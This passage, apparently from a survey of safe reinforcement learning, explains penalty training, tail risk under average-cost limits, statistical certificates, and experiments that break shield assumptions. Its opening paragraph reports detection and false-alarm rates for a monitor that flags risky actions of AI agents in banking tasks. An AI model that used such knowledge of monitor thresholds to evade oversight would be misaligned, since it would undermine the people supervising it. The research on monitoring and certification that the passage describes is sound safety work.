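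The high false-alarm rate of Kekatos and colleagues' monitor is partly due to their data. In the recordings, the user gives one instruction and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the monitor flags every action in a risky class. For the banking tasks, they also tried a narrower rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient doesn't appear in earlier account data. Compared with flagging all transfers, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. These false-alarm rates are imprecise because there were only 25 harmless banking runs, but a larger comparison across many models also found fewer false alarms with the narrower rule.

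## What testing and penalty training can certify

Developers who don't use a shield can train an agent to avoid unsafe behaviour and then test the result. This still requires a definition of unsafe behaviour, but not a formal model of the environment. The guarantees depend instead on how the developers collect their samples.

### Training with a price on cost

Penalty training usually starts from a constrained problem:

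maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a run under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the cost budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a budget of 25 for runs of up to 1,000 steps. In its navigation tasks, each violation adds one unit of cost per step.

The standard method moves the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

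max_π min_λ≥0 J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The agent learns to maximize reward minus λ times cost. Meanwhile, the algorithm keeps adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d))

Here Ĵ_C is the average cost measured in recent runs and η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. When λ is 0.5, a shortcut through a hazard is worthwhile only if it earns more than half a unit of reward per unit of cost.

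*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that in constrained reinforcement learning, some penalty weight leads to the best permitted solution if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Many other constrained problems have no such weight. The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. The expected values of the reward and the constrained quantity are linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is itself produced by some policy. The problem therefore becomes a linear program, for which the right weight exists.

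The theorem doesn't ensure that a particular training run finds this solution, because it covers the exact optimum over all policies, which a neural network only approximates. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the result can also fail if the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, in practice, the penalty multiplier often adjusts too late and then overshoots, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution.

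### What a limit on the average allows

If training succeeded completely, the expected cost would stay within d in the training environment, but this would barely limit the cost of a single run. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 units in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within the budget of 25, although one run in ten reaches four times the budget. The multiplier can't correct this, because it depends only on the average.

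Keeping the average cost within a budget d weakly limits how often runs can have high costs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a run costs c or more is at most d/c. With a budget of 25, up to a quarter of runs could cost 100 or more.

Some papers add a high-probability guarantee, but it may cover a policy's expected cost rather than the cost of each run. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy used during learning keeps its expected cost within the limit d. Individual runs of any of these policies may still exceed d.

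Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. In the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also missed the budget for the mean, so the results partly reflect training's failure to meet the constraint. The clearest example of a mean hiding much worse runs is a set of policies with a mean cost of 19, whose worst runs averaged 139. Those policies earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best policies.

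In the navigation tasks Tetteh and Fleming tried, stronger penalties, including penalties on the worst runs, made the reward collapse before the worst runs came within the budget. In two locomotion tasks with a speed limit, several methods succeeded without such a loss of reward, including ordinary multipliers with a lower budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding.

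A limit on the expected cost can also limit the probability of a violation if the cost is chosen suitably. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total over the T + 1 states of a run to be at most zero. The expected number of unsafe states is then at most δ, so the probability of entering any is at most δ. If later costs are discounted, the limit has to be slightly tighter.

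The condition is stricter than necessary. With δ = 1%, a policy fails it by entering an unsafe area in only 0.5% of runs and staying there for three steps each time, because the expected number of unsafe states is then 0.015 per run, above the limit of 0.01. Such a low limit is also hard to train for. If one run in 100 contains a single unsafe state, estimating the average to within about 10% takes around 10,000 runs.

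All these limits apply to the training environment. If the real floor is more slippery or the real sensors are noisier, J_C describes a different process from the one the agent is in, so the constraint doesn't limit the cost there.

### Certificates from runs without failures

Testing avoids the question of whether training converged. A tester fixes the policy, carries out n independent runs and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

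p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Failure probability to certify | Failure-free runs needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

If k runs fail, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ_j=0..k C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

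where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n, and 1 − δ is the confidence. This is the one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval, applied to whole runs instead of single transitions. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The tester has to choose the number of runs, n, in advance. Suppose a company plans three million runs but, after seeing one failure, extends the test to 4.7 million, which would have been enough if it had planned from the start to allow one failure. If the true failure probability is one in a million, this procedure wrongly certifies a lower probability 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

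The runs also have to be a random sample of operating conditions. Falsification, a targeted search for inputs that cause a violation, often finds bugs faster, but Manganaris and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee if it finds no violation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set out what this means for systems that must almost never fail. They cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. For an observer with no prior information, they calculate that a system with t₀ hours of failure-free operation survives another t hours with probability

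t₀/(t₀ + t)

The chance of another t₀ hours without a failure is therefore 50%. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, a system would already need to have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. A strong prior belief could shorten the test, but it would have to be justified with other evidence.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove this limit, because the frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, increasing the estimated mean time to failure 3.6-fold required almost 12 times as much total testing.

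Simulation makes millions of runs practical, but applying the resulting bound to the real system requires evidence that the real system fails about as often as the simulated one.

### A test of twelve policies

GS, Ravi and colleagues (*CORE-RL*, 2026) designed a test for customers who receive a policy without access to its code or training data. They trained twelve policies, one for each combination of four algorithms and three simulated environments, and made no further changes to them before testing. A run failed if the agent didn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeded 100. A policy could receive a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure probability was at most 5%.

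The researchers ran each policy 10,000 times in each setting. They required 90% confidence that the bounds held jointly for all noise levels in a group, which made each individual bound stricter.

Without added noise, two of the twelve policies passed. Both came from TRPO-Lagrangian, a training algorithm that uses a multiplier. In the task with a simulated four-legged robot, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy never exceeded the cost limit, while a policy from PPO-Lagrangian, another multiplier method, exceeded it in 80% of runs. Both had the same training budget of 25. The difference might not persist in policies trained with other random seeds.

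The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for a simulated car narrowly failed to qualify for the certificate. The table shows its results with and without random noise scaled to the range of each sensor or actuator signal.

| Condition | Mean cost | Runs with cost above 100 | Runs with an incomplete task | Upper bound on all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 28.9 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Actuator noise, 5% | 29.4 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
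| Actuator noise, 10% | 28.6 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Sensor noise, 5% | 37.0 | 14.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Sensor noise, 10% | 37.4 | 14.2% | 80.1% | 84.2% |

With sensor noise, the mean cost rose by less than a third, but the share of runs with very high cost rose almost fivefold. An operator who monitored only the mean would have underestimated the change.

The kind of noise also matters. With a bounded perturbation of 6% on the sensor readings, the overall failure rate was only 4.7%, so a certificate for "sensor noise up to 5%" is hard to interpret without the exact noise model.

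The policy failed the 5% criterion without noise, with 460 failures, and passed it with actuator noise, with 444. That difference is well within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that the noise helped. A failed test near the threshold means that 10,000 runs weren't enough to establish a rate below 5%, and the true rate may be above or below 5%.

GS and colleagues also bounded the mean cost with Hoeffding's inequality. If costs lie between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ the true mean is at most

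measured mean + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This bound assumes nothing else about how the costs are distributed, so it is often loose. For the car without noise, the measured mean cost over 10,000 runs is 28.9, but the upper bound on the mean is 43.9.

### Conformal prediction

A bound on the failure rate applies to the finished system. Conformal prediction can supply a number that a controller needs, such as the distance to keep from a pedestrian whose next position it can only estimate. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method's use in verifying and controlling autonomous systems.

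Suppose designers have recorded n street crossings that they didn't use to train the predictor. For each crossing, they calculate a score, here the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, s₍ₖ₎, as the safety margin:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

P(new score ≤ s₍ₖ₎) ≥ 1 − α

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 99 crossings and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, a margin of 0.8 metres covers the next crossing with probability at least 95%. This holds however inaccurate the predictor is, but an inaccurate predictor leads to a large margin.

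The assumption is exchangeability, meaning every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. Independent crossings from the same distribution meet this condition. Successive video frames from one crossing generally don't, so the example uses one score per crossing.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 crossings that the designers could have recorded, so an unlucky set may give a margin that is too small. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee for the set actually recorded. It uses the same equation as the bound on failure rates, with n − k in place of the number of failures. At 95% confidence, the margin from 99 crossings may fail in up to 9.0% of future cases, and the margin from 1,999 crossings in up to 5.8%.

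### The scenario approach

A test normally needs data that the designers didn't use for the design. The scenario approach uses the same samples for both. The designer collects N independent samples of the uncertain conditions and finds the best design that meets the requirement in all of them. If the optimization problem is convex, has m adjustable parameters and has a unique solution, the classical result is

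P(V > ε) ≤ Σ_i=0..m−1 C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

V is the probability that the finished design fails under new conditions from the same distribution. The outer probability is over the random choice of the N samples.

The shortest braking distance that covers all N recorded stops is the longest recorded stop. Choosing this distance involves one parameter, so m = 1 and the right-hand side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, as in the failure-free test. After 299 stops, the designer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future stops will be longer. A design with two parameters needs 473 samples for the same guarantee, and one with ten needs about 1,570, because a more flexible design can fit the samples too closely.

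Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Paccagnan and colleagues extend the approach to any learning algorithm with a method called Pick-to-Learn. The algorithm trains on a small part of the data and checks the result on the rest. It adds the example with the worst violation and trains again, repeating until the design satisfies the requirement on all the remaining data. The fewer examples it needs, the tighter the bound. The samples must still be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

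### Sampled barriers and reachable sets

The same formulas can support barrier and reachability arguments when the equations of motion are unknown. To estimate a reachable set, the designer simulates N runs and fits a region around their final states. The scenario or Pick-to-Learn bound then limits the probability that a new run ends outside the region. If the whole path must stay inside, each sample has to be a complete path.

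A tester can check a barrier function's condition at n randomly drawn states. If the function was fixed beforehand and every check succeeds, then with confidence 1 − δ the condition fails for at most a fraction 1 − δ^(1/n) of states, weighted by how likely the test was to draw them. According to GS and colleagues, an earlier method, PAS, constructs the barrier itself by scenario optimization and bounds the probability of unsafe transitions.

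This bound is weaker than a barrier proof, which holds at every state. After 10,000 successful checks, the condition may still fail at 0.03% of states. If a run has 1,000 steps and visits states in the same proportions as the test, the chance that the condition fails at least once could be as high as 30%. A trained agent may also spend much of its time near the boundary, where failures are most likely and a uniform sample contains few states.

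*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers certificates that a policy reaches its target with probability 1. It requires a learned certificate to be correct with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of samples exceeds a certain threshold.

### What voids a certificate

All these certificates assume that future conditions resemble the test conditions. Bounds on very low failure rates are especially sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a policy has passed three million test runs, none of them in snow, but one real run in 1,000 takes place in snow. If nothing is known about how the policy behaves in snow, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is just over one in 1,000, and more tests without snow can't bring it below that level.

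Runs that share conditions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If a warehouse robot passes 1,000 runs in each of 200 building layouts, treating these as 200,000 independent runs gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0015% on its failure rate. But a robot that always fails in 1% of layouts has a 13% chance of meeting none of those layouts in the test. For a new building, the relevant sample size is 200, and the bound is about 1.5%. Longer runs don't necessarily help either. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives a bound in which more independent trajectories reduce the estimation error but longer ones don't.

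*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) handles both levels of uncertainty. It calculates a lower bound on performance for each sampled task, then adjusts for having seen only some of the tasks and for possible errors in the individual bounds. With 200 sampled tasks and the paper's settings, a policy that passes all of them is certified for about 93% of new tasks, at 99% confidence. If performance on each task were known exactly, the figure would be 97.7%. The certified levels were never too high when compared with estimates from ten million simulated runs per environment. The paper leaves open how to account for differences between simulation and reality.

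Retraining creates a new policy, so the old test results no longer apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software repairs, since there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. Developers therefore can't simply count failure-free hours from before the repair as evidence for the repaired program.

A certificate is also invalid if developers choose a policy because it did well in the test. Suppose a company tests 100 policies on 299 runs each, and every policy truly fails in 2% of runs. A given policy has only a 0.24% chance of passing without a failure, but there is a 21% chance that at least one of the 100 will. If one does, the company would certify a failure rate below 1% for a policy that fails twice as often.

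The simplest remedy is a fresh test of the chosen policy. Alternatively, the company can divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, this raises the bound after n failure-free tests from 3.0/n to 7.6/n. GS and colleagues corrected for testing several noise levels, but separately for each policy, so a customer who picked the best of their four policies for a task would need a further correction.

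*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses old data when moving from a policy known to be safe, π₀, to a more ambitious one, π₁. It gives each past action a in a situation x the weight π₁(a | x)/π₀(a | x), so actions that π₁ would choose more often than π₀ count for more. The method caps this ratio and raises the cap only while the estimated risk stays within the user's tolerance, after a correction for limited data and for choosing the cap from the same data.

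This guarantee limits the expected loss, such as the share of false claims in medical answers. It assumes the environment itself doesn't change. It also can't cover actions the safe policy never tried, because their weights would be infinite.

### Testing the assumptions of a proof

Statistical tests can also estimate how often the assumptions of a proof hold. If an absolute shield is correct whenever assumption A holds throughout a run, then

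P(rule broken) ≤ P(A fails during the run)

For a shield that allows violations with probability p, the bound increases by p.

For the water tank, an engineer could record the peak inflow on 299 days. If it never exceeds 2 litres a second and the days are independent, the engineer can be 95% confident that the assumption fails on at most 1% of days. If all the other assumptions hold, the tank also overflows or runs dry on at most 1% of days.

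Running the shielded tank for 299 days without a violation would give the same figure. But the inflow doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so measurements of it remain valid after retraining. The engineer can also use readings from before the agent existed and see how close the peaks came to the limit. A peak of 1.95 litres a second is a warning, even though that day would count as a success in a pass-or-fail test.

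A small sample can still support a misleading choice, such as the braking limit of 2.0 m/s² from the 328 car-following cases in Aachen. If the cases were independent, harder braking could still occur under the formula's bound in up to 0.9% of future cases, about one in 110. The certificate also wouldn't cover faster roads.

With several assumptions, the failure probabilities add up, and the total omits any assumption that nobody wrote down. To limit the total for three assumptions to 0.3% at 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 4,100 failure-free observations of each. Each assumption also needs a measurement that can reveal its failure. For example, an engineer can't tell from a stuck gauge's own readings whether they are accurate, and has to compare them with a second instrument's.

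*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) combines a theorem with tests. The theorem guarantees that a controller respects its constraints in the nominal model, whatever a neural network proposes. The tests use Hoeffding bounds to estimate how often the controller uses the network's proposals and how its cost compares with that of a conventional controller. The researchers drew the starting states for the tests independently of training and model selection.

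Some assumptions depend on how the agent behaves. A car that follows too closely may make the driver ahead brake differently, and a robot that moves abruptly may startle pedestrians. The engineer has to test these assumptions on data collected while the agent is operating, and repeat the test whenever its behaviour changes.

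## Experiments that break the model on purpose

Most experiments with shields can't test the model assumption, because the researchers take the shield's model from the same simulator in which they run the agent. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* includes a collection of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. In one world, an agent crossing slippery tiles next to lava slides off course with a probability of 0.1, and the generated model has the same tiles with the same probability. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a floor is more slippery than its model. In another world, the model and the simulation differ, but the difference is harmless because the shield guards against an opponent that picks the worst possible moves, while the simulated opponent walks a fixed patrol route.

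Testing the assumption requires two models, one for computing the shield and one for running the agent, and preferably a measure of the distance between them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this distance as the average difference between the learned and true transition probabilities. In most of its environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations as a shield computed from the true model. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) computes a drone's certificate from a simple model, then tests it in a more detailed simulation that includes motor lag. In a harsher test, the experimenters make one of the designer's assumptions false.

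### Detecting and repairing a false assumption

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues ran two tests of this kind in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. Their specifications have the "assumptions → guarantees" form described earlier, in a version called GR(1):

(θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ ∧ ⋀ᵢ GF Jᵢᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ Gρˢ ∧ ⋀ᵢ GF Jᵢˢ)

The letter e marks the environment and s the system. On each side, θ is a condition on the starting state, ρ is a condition on every step, and each J is a condition that must keep recurring. F means "eventually", so GF means "again and again, forever". GR(1) covers only part of temporal logic, but computing a controller for a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for the full language.

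Once the assumptions are written out, a program can check each step against them and raise an alarm when a step violates one. This works for the step conditions, but no finite record can disprove a condition such as "the methane always clears eventually", so the program can only warn that the wait has been long.

After an alarm, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened.
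2. A synthesis program checks whether a controller can still keep every guarantee.
3. If none can, the synthesis program produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the two programs repeat this until a controller exists.
4. The synthesis program computes a new winning region, which becomes the new shield.

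The soundness theorem states that the repaired specification permits the observed history, that a controller can satisfy it, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stronger than before. The theorem therefore ensures a working shield but sets no minimum on what it enforces. The guarantees could shrink to a formula that is always true, although the search tries smaller changes first. The pause could also be a problem outside a simulation, since a real mine keeps filling while the software computes.

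### The mine pump

The first task, Minepump, uses the mine pump mentioned earlier, where pumping in methane risks an explosion. The two rules are:

G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

The training simulation enforces the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, but the deployment simulation sometimes breaks it. When both occur, one rule requires the pump to be on at the next step and the other requires it to be off.

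The static shield enforced both rules where it could and passed the agent's action through where the rules conflicted. It spent 99% of the deployment time inside the winning region, but its compliance was 0.00 because a single breach makes a run count as a failure. Every run obeyed the high-water rule but broke the methane rule. The reward function penalizes high water, so when the shield stopped blocking actions, the agents ran the pump even when methane was present.

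The repair removed the false assumption and restricted the pumping rule to times without methane:

G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

With the repaired shield, every run complied. Georgescu and colleagues also tested two constrained-training methods, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost within a set limit at every update. Both complied fully in training but almost never in deployment. The table gives the share of compliant runs in Minepump and in the second task, Seaquest.

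| Method | Minepump, training | Minepump, deployment | Seaquest, training | Seaquest, deployment | Seaquest reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Static shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Shield repaired during operation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.8 |
| Shield repaired in advance | not tested | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75.6 |
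| CPO | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 22.5 |

Most of the improvement in Minepump comes from choosing which rule to weaken. Weakening either rule would resolve the conflict, and Georgescu and colleagues kept the methane rule because they considered pumping in methane highly dangerous. A static shield that switched the pump off in every conflict would also have satisfied the repaired rules.

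Compliance here means following the repaired rules. No controller can follow the original rules in a run where high water and methane coincide, so some weaker standard was unavoidable. A score of 1.00 can therefore include runs in which the water reaches 18, the highest level the simulation allows. High water starts at a level of 10, up to 2 units flow in per step, and methane lasts four steps on average. The repaired shield forbids pumping while methane is present, so at the highest inflow an average methane episode raises the water from 10 to 18.

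### The submarine

Seaquest is an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for air. The tank holds 64 units of oxygen, and the designers assume that the submarine uses one unit per step. In deployment, consumption doubles once the level falls to 48.

The deepest point is 23 steps from the surface, so the static shield lets the submarine stay there until about 24 units of oxygen are left. At the doubled rate, 24 units last 12 steps, which is enough to get about halfway up. In almost every run with this shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen.

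The repaired shield makes the submarine turn back earlier, and no run with it broke the oxygen rule. However, the repair dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. In the specification, once oxygen starts to drain at the faster rate, it always does, so a full tank lasts only 32 steps, while round trips to those levels take 34 and 46. Compliance in Seaquest covers only the oxygen rule, which the repair left unchanged, so the score of 1.00 applies to the original safety promise but does not reflect the dropped rescue goals.

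CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also satisfied the oxygen rule in every run, but they earned far less reward than the shield repaired in advance. It is less certain that they did worse than the shield repaired during operation, because that shield's lead over PPO-Lagrangian is only about 1.5 standard errors with five training seeds per method.

Constrained training stayed safe in Seaquest but failed in Minepump because the false assumptions were of different kinds. In Seaquest, the assumed rate of air use was wrong, but a policy cautious enough to surface with plenty of air left is safe at either rate. Both methods trained with a cost limit of just 0.01, which favours such caution. In Minepump, the false assumption led to a situation the agents had never met in training, in which either action breaks one of the trained rules. Pumping early would make this situation rarer, but at the highest inflow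 even an empty mine reaches high water after five steps of methane.

The slack in Seaquest was also partly luck. The training algorithm had no information about how much faster the oxygen might drain, so nothing ensured that the policies would be cautious enough.

The specification also made the repair easier because it already contained a variable for a faster rate, a rule that oxygen then falls by two units per step, and assumptions that the faster rate never starts. The repair program only had to delete one of these assumptions. If oxygen had fallen by three units per step, deleting an assumption wouldn't have produced the right model.

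The change also came early in the dive. With 48 units of oxygen left, the submarine is at most 16 steps from the surface and has air for 24 steps. If the rate of oxygen use had doubled at 20 units instead, the static shield could have let the submarine go 19 steps deep with air for only ten, and no shield could then have saved it. The soundness theorem would still have held, because the repair may weaken the oxygen rule as well.

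### The wrong tyre grip

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) systematically varies the size of the error. Its filter keeps a car on a track while the car drives near the limit of its tyres. The filter uses a neural network to approximate the winning region for a given friction coefficient, a measure of tyre grip. The network has no proof of correctness.

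In simulation, they ran all 81 combinations of nine true grip values and nine grip values assumed by the filter, 30 times each. The controller was deliberately bad and left the track in every run without the filter.

| True grip | Grip assumed by the filter | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

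The filter tolerated errors of about 0.10 in either direction. Around a true grip of 0.92, an error of 0.30 led to violations in about 90% of runs. The edge of the safe range is approximate, since 30 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

Assuming too little grip can cause failures, even though it seems cautious, because a worst-case model has to include the real car's behaviour. A model with a grip of exactly 0.72 doesn't include a car with a grip of 0.92, which responds more sharply to the same steering. Allowing any grip from 0.72 to 0.92 would cover both. Sahin and colleagues observed that the filter's corrections for a slippery road can push a car with more grip off the track.

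They then tested the filter on a full-size electric car, with a professional driver who tried to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car stayed inside the corridor in every session. The real grip was 0.92, and the filter assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00. The simulated failures began at 0.72 and 1.12, which the team didn't try on the real car. The hardware results therefore support only the safe middle of the range. The rule also covers only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without breaking it.

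### Disturbances outside the model

So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, simulated a moving object that receives short pushes stronger than worst-case filters allow for at any moment. Two worst-case filters with different limits both allowed collisions. Their own filter limits the total effort of the disturbance instead:

∫₀ᵗ |d(s)| ds < D

Here d(s) is the disturbance at time s and D is the budget. A brief, violent push fits within the budget, and the filter prevented collisions in the paper's examples. But a weak, steady disturbance also uses up the budget. At a constant strength of 0.1, a budget of 5 lasts 50 seconds, after which the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also covers only the exact certificate, while the experiments use a learned approximation.

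In a hardware test by So and colleagues, a four-legged robot had to walk past four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. In the model, the drone flew straight at constant speed, but the real drone kept turning towards the robot at random. In one run, the drone turned into the robot's path, and a standard reachability filter failed to prevent a collision. Their own filter avoided the collision in the same situation and had the best safety rate overall.

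When a system fails under a disturbance above the assumed limit, the failure doesn't prove that exceeding the limit caused it. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot faced forces within the stated limit of 50 newtons. It still fell below the required ground clearance in 84% of trials without a filter, and in 62% with a filter that switches to a fallback at the last moment. The researchers attribute the filter's failures to errors in its neural network, made worse by the late switching. A filter that corrects the robot's movements more gradually succeeded in all 50 trials. An experiment that breaks an assumption therefore needs a comparison in which the assumption holds, such as the matched grip values in the car study.

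Single demonstrations are even harder to interpret. In *MAGICS* (2024), a person tugged at a real robot for 25 seconds with forces that peaked above 120 newtons, and the robot did not fall. But one run gives little evidence of how often it would fall.

### A filter and penalties against a human opponent

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a runtime filter with penalty training on a real robot. A four-legged robot and a person played a game in which the attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out. The robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The person used tactics that hadn't occurred in training.

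The team trained one policy with a learned filter and kept the filter on during the game. The other policies had no filter. One of them trained with early termination, which ends a training run at the first violation. Each method played ten rounds in each role.

| Method | Safe rounds, attacking | Successful rounds, attacking | Safe rounds, defending | Successful rounds, defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
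| Learned filter | 80% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Early termination | 60% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Reward penalty | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 20% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| CPO | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

CPO's perfect safety record in defence resembles its result in Seaquest. The robot wandered passively across the field and never challenged the attacker.

Ten rounds give only rough estimates. The 95% interval is 44% to 97% for eight safe rounds out of ten and 7% to 65% for three out of ten, so the difference between the filter and the reward penalty in attack could be much smaller than it looks. The filter's two unsafe attacking rounds could have several causes, including the person's tactics, differences between the real and simulated robots, and errors in the filter.

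In simulation, Wu and colleagues also added the same filter to policies that had trained without it. In the attack-and-defence game, this raised the share of safe games for CPO from 47% to 71%. For early termination, the share stayed at about 70%, and the win rate fell from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions it had to correct. A perfect shield would have kept them safe anyway, but they might still have won fewer games.

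### Who chooses the mismatch

All the simulated failure rates depend on an error that the experimenters chose. The probability of a violation in real use is

P(violation) = Σ_m P(m) · P(violation | m)

where m ranges over the possible ways in which the model and the world can differ, including no difference at all. Simulations can estimate the second factor for a given m. If the assumed grip is 0.20 too high on 1% of laps, and the 43% from the car study applies, this error adds about 0.4 percentage points to the risk per lap. But the 1% has to come from real roads, and the sum is too low if it leaves out errors that nobody thought to simulate.

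The simulated errors are also simpler than real ones. In the car study, the grip error stayed constant throughout a run, whereas a real road may have a single wet patch. In Minepump, the methane reading was always correct. A sensor stuck at "no methane", like the water tank's stuck gauge, would never raise the alarm, and the shield would make the pump run whenever the water was high, even if methane was present.

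Researchers often test a method on errors they designed it to handle. Georgescu and colleagues tested specification repair on assumptions that their program could repair, and So and colleagues tested a limit on total effort with short, strong pushes. This is a reasonable way to show that a method works as intended, but it provides little evidence about other errors. The grip experiment is more informative in this respect because Sahin and colleagues increased the error until their own filter failed.

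Real hardware introduces model errors that aren't deliberate. In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026), the model was much less accurate for a real robot arm than for the simulated one. A conventional barrier filter let the arm cross its position limit. Adding an estimate of the disturbance helped, but errors in the estimate still let the arm cross the limit at times. An error bound computed beforehand from recorded data didn't follow changes in the disturbance, so the researchers used one that adapts during operation.

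The car on the test track also differed from its model in an unplanned way. Its measured acceleration limit was off by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction, yet the car still stayed in its corridor. But experimenters also choose where and when to run hardware tests, and Sahin and colleagues held every session on dry pavement after at least 24 hours without rain.

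## Studies of how people write and check specifications

A shield with a perfect model can still permit an accident if the rule it enforces isn't the one people wanted. The rule may be missing a single symbol, or it may leave out a danger that nobody thought of.

### Five ways to get a rule wrong

Suppose an agent operates the barriers at a railway level crossing, and a shield checks its actions. The label "train" means that a train is on the crossing, "approach" that a train has just passed a sensor up the line, "car" that a car is on the tracks, and "fault" that the barrier motor has failed. "Closed" means that the barriers are closed, and "red" that the train's signal is red. Each step lasts one second, and for simplicity the barriers move within one step. G[1,30] means "at every step from 1 to 30 steps from now".

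| Error | Formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard left out | G(train → closed) | The barriers may close with a car between them and stay closed. |
| A mistranslated sentence | approach → X closed | The rule was meant for every train. Without the G it covers only the first step of operation, so the barriers may stay open for all later trains. |
| A rule that is true for an empty reason | G((approach ∧ fault) → X red) | If the software never sets "fault" to true, every run satisfies the formula, and the signal may stay green when the motor is broken. |
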